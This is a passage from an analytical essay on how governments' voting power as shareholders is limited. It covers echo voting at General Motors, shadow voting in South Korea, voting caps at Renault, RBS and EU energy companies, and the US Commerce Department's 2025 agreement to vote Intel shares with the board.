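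Only the trust had to echo other shareholders on every vote from the start. A 2009 U.S. Treasury fact sheet, *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring*, had announced that the trust would have no right to vote its shares. The agreement instead required it to attend every meeting and copy the other shareholders' votes. In ordinary votes the two rules have much the same effect, but echoing allowed the trust's shares to count toward quorums and absolute majorities.

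Until General Motors sold shares to the public in November 2010, the Treasury and Canada could vote almost as they liked, although they had to support certain board nominees. The trust copied their votes, so echo voting benefited the Treasury itself as a large holder. By the formula above, its 61 percent stake had an effective weight of 74 percent. The Treasury already controlled ordinary votes, so the extra weight made little difference, but a government with 45 percent would have gained a majority this way.

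The public offering turned the rule for the two governments around. From then on they could not vote, apart from these exceptions:

- They could vote freely on electing and removing directors, provided that they supported the trust's nominee.
- They could vote for or against a change of control, such as a merger that needed shareholders' approval.
- They could vote on changes to the charter or bylaws that affected either of these subjects.
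- On anything else, they had to echo, but only to the extent that the shareholders could not act without their votes.

So the two governments did not normally echo other shareholders. The last exception dealt with abstentions, which General Motors counted as votes against most proposals. Without it, a government that attended to make up a quorum but did not vote might have defeated a popular proposal. At the company's first public annual meeting, in June 2011, shareholders elected 11 directors, confirmed the auditor and gave an advisory vote on pay. The Treasury could vote as it liked on the directors, but could not vote on the auditor or pay unless its votes were needed.

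When several holders must each copy everyone else's votes, none of them can vote first. The drafters solved this by having the governments leave out each other and the trust when they worked out the proportions to copy, while the trust left out only itself and its affiliates. As a result, the trust copied whatever the governments chose in elections of directors. All three also left out the votes of the company's directors and executive officers, so management could not use its own shares to influence how they voted.

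On paper, the restriction was binding. No party could change the agreement without the signatures of all the others, and all accepted that a court could order them to comply. Only the parties and the UAW could enforce it, not ordinary shareholders. If a holder failed to echo when required, General Motors could cast the votes itself, and its vote overrode the holder's as far as the law allowed. The weak point was the company's independence from the Treasury, which had chosen ten of its first thirteen directors. Canada and the trust were better placed than the company to object.

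The parties replaced the July agreement in October 2009, when the company got a new parent, according to a later General Motors filing. The new terms were apparently much the same. The July agreement applied to each holder until that holder owned less than 2 percent. The Treasury still owned about 17.7 percent in early 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2013). Canada owned about 5 percent at the end of 2014, according to the Canada Development Investment Corporation's *Annual Report 2014* (2014).

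### Shadow voting in South Korea

South Korea used echo voting on a much larger scale, though not for state-owned shares. Investors' shares there are registered with the Korea Securities Depository, and many owners never gave voting instructions. According to ISS's *2015 Proxy Season Review* (2015), a company could ask the depository to vote these shares in line with those whose owners had given instructions. Koreans called this shadow voting.

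Companies wanted echo voting because of an unusual rule on resolutions. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of the votes at the meeting, and the votes in favor must also represent at least a quarter of all issued shares (Cho, Jeon and colleagues, *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*, 2025). Echo voting cannot change the result when a simple majority is enough, but it routinely changed results under this rule. If the holders of 15 percent of the shares vote, with 14 percent in favor and 1 percent against, the resolution fails. If the depository echoes those votes with another 40 percent, the votes in favor rise to about 51 percent of all shares and the resolution passes.

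The authorities came to see this convenience as the problem. A company that could count on the depository had little reason to persuade small investors to vote. ISS found that 98 percent of listed companies held their 2015 annual meetings in March, so anyone who owned shares in several of them would have struggled to attend. In *Government Proposes Measures to Improve Corporate Practices of Annual General Meetings* (2019), the Financial Services Commission complained that such crowding and hurried proceedings had made many meetings a mere formality. The government first planned to end shadow voting in 2014, but let it continue for the election of auditors at companies that offered electronic voting and asked all their shareholders for proxies. It ended the practice entirely at the end of 2017 to encourage minority shareholders to take part.

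The change immediately made it harder for some companies to pass resolutions. The Financial Services Commission's *Result of 2018 Annual General Meetings of Listed Companies* (2018) counted 76 companies that could not gather enough votes for a resolution that spring. All but five were on Kosdaq, the market for smaller companies, and 56 failed to appoint an auditor. By 2020 the number that failed to appoint auditors or audit committee members had reached 315, according to Asia Business Daily's *Reflecting on the 2020 Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2020). The newspaper mainly blamed a separate rule that limits large shareholders' votes on these appointments, as well as the difficulty of holding meetings during the pandemic.

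Participation improved slowly. The proportion of votes cast electronically rose from 1.76 percent in 2017 to 3.9 percent in 2018. It reached a record 12.4 percent of shares in 2025 (Asia Business Daily's *This Year's Annual General Meeting Electronic Voting Participation Rate at 12.4%* (2025)).

The Korean case for abolition applies only partly to a state-held stake. The depository was voting on behalf of owners who could have voted themselves, and the reform aimed to make companies seek out those owners. Companies have no such reason to seek out a government that has agreed to echo other shareholders. But a large echoing stake still lets managers pass resolutions when very few other shareholders vote, and the Korean record suggests that managers will come to rely on this.

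### Insiders or officials

The main objection to echo voting is that it strengthens insiders. The formula shows that it does, but in ordinary votes a ban on voting or non-voting stock raises a founder's weight by just as much. The state can counterbalance the founder only by voting on its own judgment, which voting restrictions are meant to prevent. The objection is therefore about whether the state should take a large voting stake in a founder-controlled company at all.

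A legislature could reduce the effect by leaving insiders out of the votes that the state copies, as at General Motors. A founder with 20 percent would then have a weight of 20 percent at full turnout, whatever the state's stake. But the state's votes could then change the result, whereas copying all the other shareholders preserves it. Suppose the founder supports a resolution, the state owns half the company, and the outside holders' 30 percent splits 9 for and 21 against. Without the state, the resolution passes by 29 to 21. If the state copies only the outside holders, it adds 15 votes for and 35 against, and the resolution fails by 44 to 56.

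Among rules that keep the state's votes in use, echoing is the only one that lets neither officials nor directors decide how to cast them. Its defenders slightly overstate this when they reply that no other rule leaves the state without a choice, since non-voting stock also gives officials nothing to decide. A promise to vote with the board removes the formal choice but gives management control of the state's votes. A plain ban on voting can still let officials decide whether to attend, which may determine whether there is a quorum. Echoing removes the state's choice only if it applies to every vote, and neither the Treasury nor Canada accepted such a rule in 2009. Both kept their freedom over the choice of directors, the power a head of government would most want.

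Even under a complete echo rule, the government can affect the result indirectly by pressuring other shareholders, whose votes the rule multiplies. If a public pension fund owns 5 percent of a company and a ministry echoes with 50 percent, the fund effectively casts 10 percent of the votes, and a minister who can influence the fund benefits from the increase. General Motors' agreement kept the two governments from copying each other, but it did not mention other public investors. A safer rule would exclude the votes of every body the government controls when calculating the echo.

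## Caps on the votes a state may cast

A voting cap limits the votes a holder may cast, however many shares it owns. Below the cap the state votes as it likes, so it has more freedom than under a complete ban or echo rule. Italian and Spanish laws capped the votes of state-owned investors in the two countries' energy companies until the EU's highest court struck both laws down. The French government agreed by contract to a cap at Renault, which reduced the state's weight in routine votes. The British government also accepted a contractual cap at the Royal Bank of Scotland, but the Treasury kept control of the bank.

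### How much influence a cap leaves

Suppose the state owns 50 of a company's 100 shares and may vote only 10 of them. If its other 40 votes drop out of the count and everyone else votes, the state has 10 of the remaining 60 votes, or 16.7 percent. In general, let *s* be the state's stake and *c* the cap, both as fractions of all votes. At full turnout the state's effective weight is

*c* / (1 − *s* + *c*).

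This weight is always more than *c* when the cap applies, because the excess votes no longer count toward the total. If the other holders vote only a fraction *t* of their shares, the weight rises to *c* / (*t*(1 − *s*) + *c*). The table shows how a 10 percent cap affects stakes of different sizes.

| State's stake | State's weight if everyone votes | Weight if 75% of the other shares vote | Share of other holders' votes its side then needs |
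|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.1% | 14.3% | 41.7% |
| 35% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 21.1% | 36.7% |
| 70% | 25.0% | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 57.1% | none |

A fixed cap therefore gets weaker as the stake grows. The state still wins ordinary votes alone if its permitted votes, *c*, outnumber those cast by all other holders, *t*(1 − *s*). With a 10 percent cap and 75 percent turnout, that happens once it owns more than about 87 percent of the company. With a smaller stake it can't win alone, but it can decide the vote when the other holders are closely divided. Under the same cap and turnout, a state with 50 percent of the shares would decide any vote in which its side has between 37 and 63 percent of the other holders' votes.

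A cap also gives private shareholders more weight, though less than a ban does. In a company where the state owns half the shares, a founder with 20 percent has 33 percent of the effective vote if the state's cap is 10 percent, and 40 percent if the state is banned from voting.

The rule must also specify what happens to the excess votes. If the state leaves them unused, they make no difference to ordinary resolutions but count against a Delaware merger, as they would under a ban on voting. With 40 of 100 votes unused, the merger would need more than 50 of the other 60, or over 83 percent. If the charter removes the excess votes from the total, the merger needs only a majority of the 60.

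The state can also cast the excess neutrally, half for and half against. In the same example, this adds 20 votes to each side, so the merger again needs more than 30 of the other 60. For a resolution that requires a two-thirds majority, the neutral split is two-thirds for and one-third against. Neutral votes never change the result, and they count toward a quorum. Unlike echoed votes, they don't depend on how anyone else votes, so the state can cast them in advance. But they distort the published figures. If a resolution wins 80 percent of the other 60 votes, the half-and-half split reduces its reported support to 68 percent.

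### Italy and Spain

Italy introduced its cap in May 2001, while it was liberalizing its electricity and gas markets. The cap automatically suspended votes above 2 percent of an energy company's capital if the buyer was a state-owned company that was not listed on a stock market and dominated its home market, according to *Protectionisme van Italiaanse energiebedrijven* on the Dutch site Parlement.com. NS Energy reported that the cap targeted Électricité de France because Italians felt that it guarded its own market while buying a large share of theirs. With 20 percent of an Italian company, the French firm would have had an effective voting weight of only 2.4 percent.

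The European Commission took Italy to court. In March 2005 Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the judges, concluded that the restrictions on companies controlled by other member states broke EU law (Agence Europe's *Advocate General Kokott rules Italian “golden shares” law is in breach* (2005)). The European Court of Justice agreed that June, ruling that Italy had violated Article 56 of the EC Treaty, which protects the free movement of capital between member states (*Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Italienische Republik* (2005)). The court reasoned that investors without votes cannot take an effective part in managing a company, and that no overriding public interest justified the restriction. The European Commission (2006) closed the case in October 2006, after Italy had complied.

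Spain gave its officials more discretion. A law of December 1999 restricted the votes of public bodies in Spanish energy companies, and parliament amended it four years later. As described in Parlement.com's *Protectionisme van energiebedrijven*, the Commission still objected that the authorities had too much freedom to decide whether a public body could vote, and that the system went further than Spain needed to protect its energy supply. In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2008), the European Court of Justice found a breach of the same article. Spain's amendment had not gone far enough, according to a law firm's note, mmmm.es' *Judgement from the European Court of Justice on the Rato Act*.

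The two rulings make it hard for an EU country to cap the votes of other governments' companies, whether the cap applies automatically or at officials' discretion. They probably don't prevent a government from capping its own votes, because Article 56 protects investors and such a cap restrains only the investor that chose it. A legislature's cap on the votes of all public bodies, including foreign ones, would be harder to defend.

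### Caps that strengthen the state

Some caps increase the state's power by limiting other shareholders' votes. For example, a charter might limit every holder except the state to 5 percent of the votes. If the state and a private investor each own 30 of the company's 100 shares, with one vote per share, the investor can cast only 5 votes. At full turnout, the state then casts 30 of 75 votes, or 40 percent.

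Germany's Volkswagen Act of 1960 barred every shareholder from casting more than 20 percent of the company's total votes. The regional government of Lower Saxony owned only about 20 percent of the shares, so it lost almost no votes to the cap. A private investor who bought 51 percent would also have been limited to 20 of every 100 votes. At full turnout, that investor and Lower Saxony would each have had 29 percent of the votes actually cast. The Act also required a majority of more than 80 percent for decisions that need 75 percent at other German companies, so Lower Saxony could block them with a stake that would normally be too small.

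In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled that the voting cap and the 80 percent majority rule together breached the free movement of capital. Germany repealed the cap but kept the majority rule, and in 2013 the court accepted that this was enough to comply. Lower Saxony therefore lost its protection against a dominant private owner but kept its veto over major decisions.

The European Court of Justice applied similar logic to AEM, an Italian energy distributor, in *Federconsumatori and Others v Comune di Milano* (2007). According to the advocate general's opinion, the city of Milan had reduced its stake from 51 percent to 33.4 percent but could still appoint most of the directors. The judges objected that this privilege gave the city more control than its shareholding justified.

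### Renault

The cap at Renault came out of a dispute over double votes. France's Florange law gives investors two votes for each share they have held for more than two years, unless the company's shareholders opt out by a two-thirds majority. The French state and the Japanese carmaker Nissan each owned 15 percent of Renault. But Nissan could not vote its shares, because Renault owned 43.4 percent of Nissan and French law suspends votes in such cross-holdings. In a statement before its April 2015 meeting, Renault (2015) said that the state therefore had 17.8 percent of the votes, which double voting would raise to 28 percent. Nissan objected, and Renault's board asked shareholders to opt out.

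The government responded by buying shares to defeat the proposal, according to DW's *France buys more Renault shares* (2015). Emmanuel Macron, then the economy minister, spent €1.2 billion to raise the state's stake to 19.7 percent, according to a Reuters report carried by Mediapart. IndustryWeek's *France Increasing Renault Investment to Gain Blocking Stake* (2015) put the new stake at 23.2 percent, which is apparently the state's share of the votes, since only about 85 percent of Renault's shares carried any. That was enough for the state alone to defeat a resolution that needed a two-thirds majority, as long as turnout stayed below about 70 percent. The opt-out proposal failed on April 30 (Reuters' *Renault shareholders reject 'one share, one vote'* (2015)).

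The parties reached a compromise in December. As Renault (2015) announced in *Renault Board Approves Alliance Stability Covenant between Renault and Nissan*, the state kept its double votes but accepted a cap, Nissan's shares still carried no votes, and Renault promised not to interfere in Nissan's governance. Mediapart reported that the cap was settled only after Renault's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, interrupted a five-hour board meeting to speak to the minister.

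In February 2016, the French state and Renault signed an agreement that limited how many votes the state could cast freely. Groupe Renault's *2020 Universal Registration Document* gives the limit as 17.9 percent of all the votes that shareholders were entitled to cast, or 20 percent if the shareholders at the meeting held more than 70 percent of the voting shares. The state had to cast the rest of its votes neutrally.

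To apply the cap, BNP Paribas Securities Services, the custodian of Renault's shares, helped manage seven accounts that held the state's shares. One account held the 17.9 percent that the state always voted freely. The other 10.7 percent was in two sets of three accounts, and each set was divided into a half, a third and a sixth. On an ordinary resolution, the state voted the half in favor and the rest against. On a resolution that needed two-thirds, it voted the half and the sixth in favor and the third against. When attendance exceeded 70 percent, the state could also vote the smaller set, with 2.1 percent of the votes, freely. The state therefore did not have to work out a new split for each resolution, and an outside firm could see how the shares in each account were voted.

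At the end of 2020 the state had 28.6 percent of the votes before the cap. With a ceiling of 17.9 percent, its effective weight at full turnout was 20 percent, slightly more than before double voting. Its weight was much higher at realistic turnouts. If 70 percent of all votes were present, including all of the state's own, the cap reduced its weight from 41 percent to 30 percent. The state's side then needed 28 percent of the other votes present to win, compared with 15 percent without a cap. At 75 percent attendance, the second, higher ceiling also gave the state a weight of about 30 percent, which mostly made up for the influence it would have lost as more of the other holders voted.

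The state could still swing a close vote. In April 2016, less than three months after it signed the agreement, 54.12 percent of the votes went against Ghosn's pay for the previous year (Renault (2016)). *Renault board maintains CEO pay deal despite shareholder revolt* (Frost (2016)) reports that the state's votes were decisive. The result was advisory, and the board confirmed the €7.2 million package the same day.

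According to the auditors' report in Groupe Renault's document, the agreement capped the state's votes on most ordinary resolutions, including the election of directors other than the state's own representatives, but not on most extraordinary ones. The cap made it harder for the government to choose Renault's board. Extraordinary resolutions, which cover major changes, need a two-thirds majority, so the state, with 28.6 percent of the votes, could still block one alone unless turnout exceeded about 86 percent.

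The agreement also had an unusual penalty that let Renault seek to convert all the state's shares into bearer shares if the state broke its promise, which would have removed their double votes for two years (Groupe Renault). On the 2020 figures, this would have cut the state's share of the votes from 28.6 percent to about 16.7 percent, below the cap. The state could therefore have ended up with less influence by breaking its promise in one vote than by keeping it. However, the penalty depended on Renault's board being willing to act against its largest voting shareholder.

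Macron, by then president, had the state sell the extra shares in November 2017 for €1.21 billion, which took its holding back to 15 percent (Bloomberg's *French Government Eases Grip on Renault With $1.4 Billion Sale* (2017)). The cap lasted until November 8, 2023, when a new agreement gave Nissan votes in Renault. According to Renault Group's *Universal registration document 2023* (2024), Renault and the state then signed a deed ending the cap, which let the state vote all its shares freely again. At the end of that year, the state had 22.45 percent of the votes, out of a total that included Nissan's. Renault Group's *Brochure de convocation* (2026) lists no older related-party agreement with the state as still in force.

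Shareholders with 307.8 million votes took part in Renault's 2025 annual meeting (Renault Group (2025)). If the French state still had the 44.4 million double-vote shares it held in 2023, it could have cast about 29 percent of those votes. It would then have needed only 30 percent of the other votes to win an ordinary resolution.

Renault and Nissan kept caps on their votes in each other, backed by a stronger device than the seven accounts use. Each may cast up to 15 percent of the other's votes. Renault transferred the rest of its Nissan shares, 28.4 percent of the company, to a French trust that votes them neutrally, with limited exceptions (Renault Group, 2023). Renault still receives the dividends and the proceeds of any sale. A government could also put its shares above a cap into a trust, and would then need the trustee's cooperation to break the cap.

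### The Royal Bank of Scotland

By November 2009 the British Treasury owned 70.3 percent of the ordinary shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and was about to invest another £25.5 billion. RBS's *Proposed accession to the Asset Protection Scheme* (2009) explains that the Treasury would receive "B shares", which generally carried no votes at ordinary shareholders' meetings. The B shares raised the Treasury's economic interest in the bank to 84.4 percent but left its percentage of the ordinary shares unchanged.

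The Treasury could convert the B shares into ordinary ones, so the contract added two limits. The Treasury could not convert any B shares if it would then own more than 75 percent of the ordinary shares. It also could not vote its B shares to the extent that this would take it above 75 percent of all the votes shareholders were eligible to cast on a resolution.

Neither limit prevented control. With its 70.3 percent, the Treasury could already elect or remove the whole board, and RBS warned investors that the Treasury might gain significant influence over directors, senior appointments and pay if it stopped respecting the bank's commercial decisions. The Treasury could even pass a special resolution alone, which required 75 percent of the votes cast, unless holders of more than about 79 percent of the other shares voted. The ceiling was probably meant to protect the bank's stock market listing,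 which at the time normally required at least a quarter of the shares to be in public hands.

In a separate, more restrictive promise, the Treasury agreed not to vote on related-party transactions, such as deals between itself and the bank, as long as it was a substantial shareholder. This in effect capped its votes at zero where its conflict of interest was clearest. The figures in FinancialReports' *AGM Information* (2019) suggest that it abstained on a resolution to let the bank buy back the Treasury's shares. Holders of 29.5 percent of the capital voted on that resolution, compared with 91 percent on a proposal for a shareholder committee. UKGI (2020), which manages the government's shareholdings, also did not vote on the buyback the following year and described this as its previous practice.

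The Treasury lost its majority only by selling shares. The Treasury's holding fell below 50 percent in March 2022 after the bank bought back some of its shares, according to *UK Government ownership* by NatWest Group, as the bank was later named.

### Where to set the ceiling

A legislature that wants to hold the state to a fixed weight has to lower the cap as the stake grows. For a target weight *w*, the cap should be

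*c* = *w* × *t*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *w*).

If a state owns half of a company, limiting it to 10 percent of the votes cast requires a cap of 5.6 percent of all possible votes at full turnout, or 4.2 percent if only 75 percent of the other shares vote. Since nobody knows the turnout in advance, it is simpler to limit the state to a percentage of the votes cast, after removing its excess votes. Inspectors could apply this limit when they count the votes. Renault's ceilings were percentages of all possible votes, so the state's share of the votes cast rose far above them at ordinary turnouts.

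The cap also has to cover the government as a whole. If it applies to each holder separately, two departments with 10 percent each can together cast 20 percent of the votes under a 10 percent cap. The RBS contract partly addressed this by counting shares held on the Treasury's behalf toward the 75 percent ceiling. In the United States, where several agencies hold stakes in companies, a cap would need to apply to the combined votes of all federal bodies.

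## Pledges to stay passive and agreements to vote with the board

Governments that take stakes in companies often make a passive-ownership pledge, a statement or contract in which an owner promises not to use its shares to influence the company. In August 2025, the United States signed a vote-with-the-board agreement with Intel, a contract that obliges a shareholder to vote as the company's directors recommend. The agreement makes it hard for the government to vote out Intel's directors, but it also makes it harder for other shareholders to do so.

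### Declarations

The British government gave an early pledge of this kind in 1914, when it bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (now BP) to secure fuel for the navy. The purchase contract let it appoint two directors who could veto the board's decisions. In a letter that May, the Treasury assured the company that the directors would use the veto only on matters of general policy, such as foreign and military questions or a sale of the business. It declined to write this limit into the contract, so the directors' contractual veto power did not change.

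The assurance did not cover the government's votes as majority shareholder. The government seems to have kept the assurance, since its directors are not known to have used the veto in the decades that followed. But this is weak evidence of restraint, because managers who expect a veto will usually drop a proposal before it reaches the board.

In June 2009 President Obama described the United States as a reluctant shareholder in General Motors. Under the principles in the Treasury's fact sheet on the rescue, the government would sell such stakes as soon as practicable, stay out of day-to-day operations and put no officials on the companies' boards. It would vote only on core governance issues, including the choice of directors and major transactions.

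The Treasury largely kept to these principles in its voting, partly because its contracts with Citigroup and General Motors required it to follow some of them. It did vote at its own discretion on Citigroup's stock award for employees, which stretched the idea of a core governance issue. It evidently took its promise to exit seriously, since it sold its General Motors shares at a loss that Fortune (2025) put at roughly $10 billion. But the principles allowed the government to vote on directors, so a president could have replaced a board without violating them.

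In November 2008 the British Treasury set up UK Financial Investments, a company it wholly owned, to manage its stakes in the Royal Bank of Scotland and other rescued banks. The company's mandate was to manage them commercially and at arm's length from the government, without interfering in the banks' daily business. It could still vote the shares, and in April 2009 it voted against the Royal Bank of Scotland's pay report after a public row over the former chief executive's pension.

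How far ministers kept their distance is disputed. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticized the arrangement as a cover for direct government control and recommended winding the company up. Such an intermediary can give officials a reason to refuse a minister's request, but a government that owns it can rewrite its mandate.

All three pledges were discretionary restrictions, whose survival depended on each government's wish to be seen as a restrained owner.

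### What Intel issued

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed in August, reproduces the company's August 22 agreement with the US Department of Commerce. Commerce agreed to pay out $8.9 billion, of which $5.7 billion came from grants Intel had already won under the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to supply chips for defense. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares and a warrant. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed for the department, and chief executive Lip-Bu Tan signed for Intel. President Trump also signed, although he was not a party.

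The deal closed on August 27, according to a second *Form 8-K* from Intel (2025). Commerce could not vote all the shares at once.

| What Intel issued | Number of shares | When Commerce can vote them |
|---|---|---|
| Shares delivered at closing | 274.6 million | From August 27, 2025 |
| Shares in escrow | 158.7 million | As Intel receives Secure Enclave money, at one share per $20 |
| Warrant | Up to 240.5 million | Only if Commerce exercises it and Intel settles in shares |

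Intel holds the escrowed shares itself, and the Commerce Department has no votes or other rights in them until they are released. If any remain in escrow when the program's payment period ends, Commerce gets half of them without paying more, and Intel cancels the rest. This applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, so the government would gain some votes even if it had withheld the money.

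The warrant lets Commerce buy shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. The warrant expires after five years. Intel may settle in cash, which would give the government no further votes. If Intel settles in shares, it delivers only enough to cover the government's gain. At $95 a share, the price of Intel's new stock offering in August 2026, the government would receive about 190 million shares if it exercised the whole warrant.

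Intel's press release put the government's stake at 9.9 percent. This overstates the government's votes, because it includes shares held in escrow and implies a total of about 4.4 billion Intel shares, when there were about 5 billion by March 2026. Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) put the stake at 8.4 percent, assuming the release of 149.4 million shares that were still in escrow. Without those, the Commerce Department had 283.9 million shares, or 5.7 percent of the votes. The August offering added 242 million shares to the total, which would have cut the department's share of the votes to about 5.4 percent if it received nothing more from escrow.

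At the closing, Commerce also dropped most of the conditions on Intel's CHIPS Act grants. Intel no longer had to meet project milestones, share surplus cash flow with the government or follow workforce policies beyond what the law required. Some limits remained, including those on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on spending the grants on dividends or share buybacks. Commerce gave up specific rules about Intel's conduct and received shares that it must generally vote as Intel's directors recommend.

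### Ordinary shares with ordinary votes

Press reports written while the deal was still under discussion described the stake as non-voting. Three days before the signing, Lutnick said that the plan would give the government no governance or voting rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025). Fortune also reported his assurance that non-voting shares would constrain the government. An Associated Press story published after the announcement, carried by PBS as *U.S. has gained 10% stake in Intel for $11.1 billion* (2025), still called the 433.3 million shares non-voting stock.

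The U.S. government's shares in Intel are ordinary common stock. According to Intel's proxy statement, the company has a single class of shares with one vote each. The press release on the investment may have caused confusion about voting rights by describing it as "passive ownership" with no board seat and no other governance or information rights. The next sentence said that the government would vote with the board on most matters.

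Trump overstated the government's control when he announced that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL". More than a third of the shares were to go into escrow, and Intel's directors would determine most of the votes on the rest.

Mistaking the government's Intel shares for non-voting stock matters most to the company's other shareholders, because the government's votes count against them in any dispute with the board.

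### The duty to vote and its exceptions

Commerce must attend every shareholder meeting, or send a proxy, so that its shares count toward the quorum. It must vote all of them for each nominee and proposal the board recommends and against any it does not. When shareholders try to act by written consent without a meeting, Commerce may not consent unless the board recommends the action.

The government's duty to vote with Intel's board covers the election of directors and mergers, both of which the Treasury remained free to vote on as it chose at Citigroup in 2009. The government has therefore given up the votes that would do most to change who runs Intel.

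Commerce may vote as it wishes in three situations:

- when the vote is about Intel taking, or failing to take, an action that would violate the agreement or the warrant;
- when the vote seeks to end Intel's relationship with the federal government, or any part of it, or otherwise do that relationship material harm;
- when the result would materially harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant.

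These exceptions matter only when Commerce disagrees with the board. The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is the broadest, because the company deals with Washington as a supplier, a grant recipient and a regulated exporter. If the board recommended a merger with a foreign chipmaker, Commerce could argue that the deal was an attempt to loosen those ties. It would have a weaker argument in an ordinary election, because re-electing a director whom the president dislikes might annoy the White House but doesn't "seek" to damage the relationship.

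Commerce also never has to vote in a way that conflicts with applicable laws. This exception is broader than a routine safeguard because the agreement defines laws to include administrative orders, and even requests, from any governmental authority, "whether or not having the force of law". Those authorities include the US government and its agencies. Read literally, the definition could allow a presidential order to oppose a director to release Commerce from its duty to support that director.

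A court might well reject this reading, since it would let the executive cancel its own promise at will, but Intel could not count on that. Some courts read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it, and this agreement rules out that approach. An exclusion for orders and requests from the US executive would have removed the problem.

The duty is also limited to shares that Intel issued under the agreement or the warrant. If Commerce or another department bought more Intel stock on the market, the clause would not restrict how it voted those shares. The clause also does not stop Commerce from criticizing the directors or urging other shareholders to replace them. Commerce could apparently even nominate a rival candidate, though it would have to vote its own shares against that person unless the board changed its recommendation.

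### If the government sells, renegotiates or breaks its promise

The duty has no end date, but it applies only while Commerce is both the registered and the beneficial owner of the shares, so a buyer could vote them freely. Commerce could not sell during the first year, and it may now sell only in broadly syndicated offerings, which place shares with many investors, or in government auctions. These limits make it difficult to sell the whole block to a friendly investor who would vote as the president wished. They also appear to rule out a direct sale to a hostile bidder, which gives Intel's directors some further protection.

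The same limit should prevent Commerce from moving the stake to another department or to a new national investment fund. But Intel could agree to such a transfer, and if it did so without asking the new holder for a matching promise, the duty to vote with the board would end. Commerce may also pledge the shares as collateral for a loan, and the voting clause does not mention a lender that takes them after a default.

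Both parties must sign any change to the agreement, except that Commerce can make changes on its own if later federal statutes require them. Congress could therefore impose different voting rules, but the president could not do so unless Congress or Intel agreed.

The need for Intel's consent is the weaker of these two barriers. The company can waive its rights in writing without a shareholder vote, and a board under pressure might do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Rejection will have consequences* that, according to Intel's notes of a call in August 2025, a Commerce lawyer warned the company not to treat the share deal as a negotiation.

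If Commerce voted against the board in breach of the agreement, Intel would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington or the Court of Federal Claims. The agreement expressly entitles Commerce to a court order requiring Intel to register the shares for sale, but it doesn't expressly entitle Intel to an order enforcing Commerce's duty to vote with the board. It also doesn't let Intel cast the government's votes itself, a backup power that Citigroup and General Motors had.

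Intel warned investors in the same 2025 filing that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain". In March 2026, a shareholder sued Lutnick, Commerce and Intel's directors. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) challenges the directors' decision to accept the deal, so the case would not show whether Intel could stop the government from casting a vote that the agreement forbids.

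### The 2026 annual meeting

Intel held its first annual meeting with the government as a shareholder on May 13, 2026. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows that the results matched the board's recommendations on all eight proposals. Shareholders elected all 11 directors, confirmed the auditor, backed executive pay and approved two employee stock plans. They rejected three shareholder proposals, which asked Intel to report on its exposure to China and its human rights checks, and to permanently separate the roles of chair and chief executive.

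The filing gives only vote totals, so it doesn't show how Commerce voted. But the government held 283.9 million shares, and every nominee except Steve Sanghi received fewer than 200 million votes against, so Commerce can't have voted all its shares against any of those nominees. Sanghi received 281.7 million votes against, which is also less than the government's holding, but the margin is thin, and the figure for the holding dates from four days after the cutoff date for voting eligibility.

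Commerce therefore almost certainly did not vote all its shares against any director. It cannot have abstained with all of them either, since no nominee received more than about 19 million abstentions. By the same reasoning, it did not vote all its shares against the auditor or the employee purchase plan, or in favor of the report on China. On executive pay, the other stock plan and the remaining two shareholder proposals, the losing side had more than 283.9 million votes, so the totals do not show whether Commerce voted with that side.

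Commerce could also have been among the holders of about 21 percent of the shares who did not take part, though that would have breached its duty to attend. Most likely, it voted with the board throughout, as the agreement required.

Commerce's votes did not decide any item. The narrowest result was on the larger stock plan, which passed by 2.71 billion votes to 507 million and would have passed easily whether or not Commerce supported it. The meeting did little to test the agreement, since nothing suggests that the government wanted a different result on any item.

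### Why the agreement protects directors

Suppose the state owns a fraction *s* of a company and must vote with the board. If everyone votes, opponents of the board need more than half of all the votes, and they have to find them among the 1 − *s* that the state does not own. They therefore need more than

0.5 / (1 − *s*)

of the remaining votes. With a stake of 9.9 percent, that is 55.5 percent. With a stake of 50 percent, the opponents would need more than all the remaining votes, which is impossible.

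The hurdle is higher when some of the other shareholders don't vote. If *t* is again turnout among the other holders, opponents need more than

0.5 + *s* / (2*t*(1 − *s*))

of the votes those holders cast. Shares that belong to the directors or their allies raise the hurdle again. The last column of the table assumes that everyone votes and that such allies own another 20 percent of the company. It gives the support that opponents need among everybody else.

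| State's stake | Support opponents need if everyone votes | If 75% of the other shares vote | If the board's allies own another 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 67.3% |
| 9.9% | 55.5% | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 35% | 76.9% | 85.9% | impossible |
| 50% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

In an ordinary election, the threshold for winning stays at half of the other holders' votes if the government holds non-voting stock, is barred from voting or uses echo voting. An agreement to vote with the board lowers that threshold for the board's candidates. Intel acknowledged this in its 2025 filing, warning that the government's duty to vote with the board would reduce other shareholders' influence over the choice of directors.

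At Intel, the effect of the agreement to vote with the board is still modest. About 3.2 billion votes were cast for or against each director in 2026. If the Commerce Department voted with the board, opponents would have needed 54.8 percent of the other holders' votes to reject a nominee. Intel has no dominant founder, and its directors and executives together own less than 1 percent of the shares. In a company whose founder holds a large stake, the same agreement could leave the other shareholders unable to reject the board's nominees, even if the state owned much less than half of the shares.

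The main argument for the agreement is that it keeps the government from acting like an activist investor. Directors can turn down a minister's request without expecting the state to vote against them at the next meeting. In votes on directors, this protection is stronger than any the US Treasury accepted in 2009.

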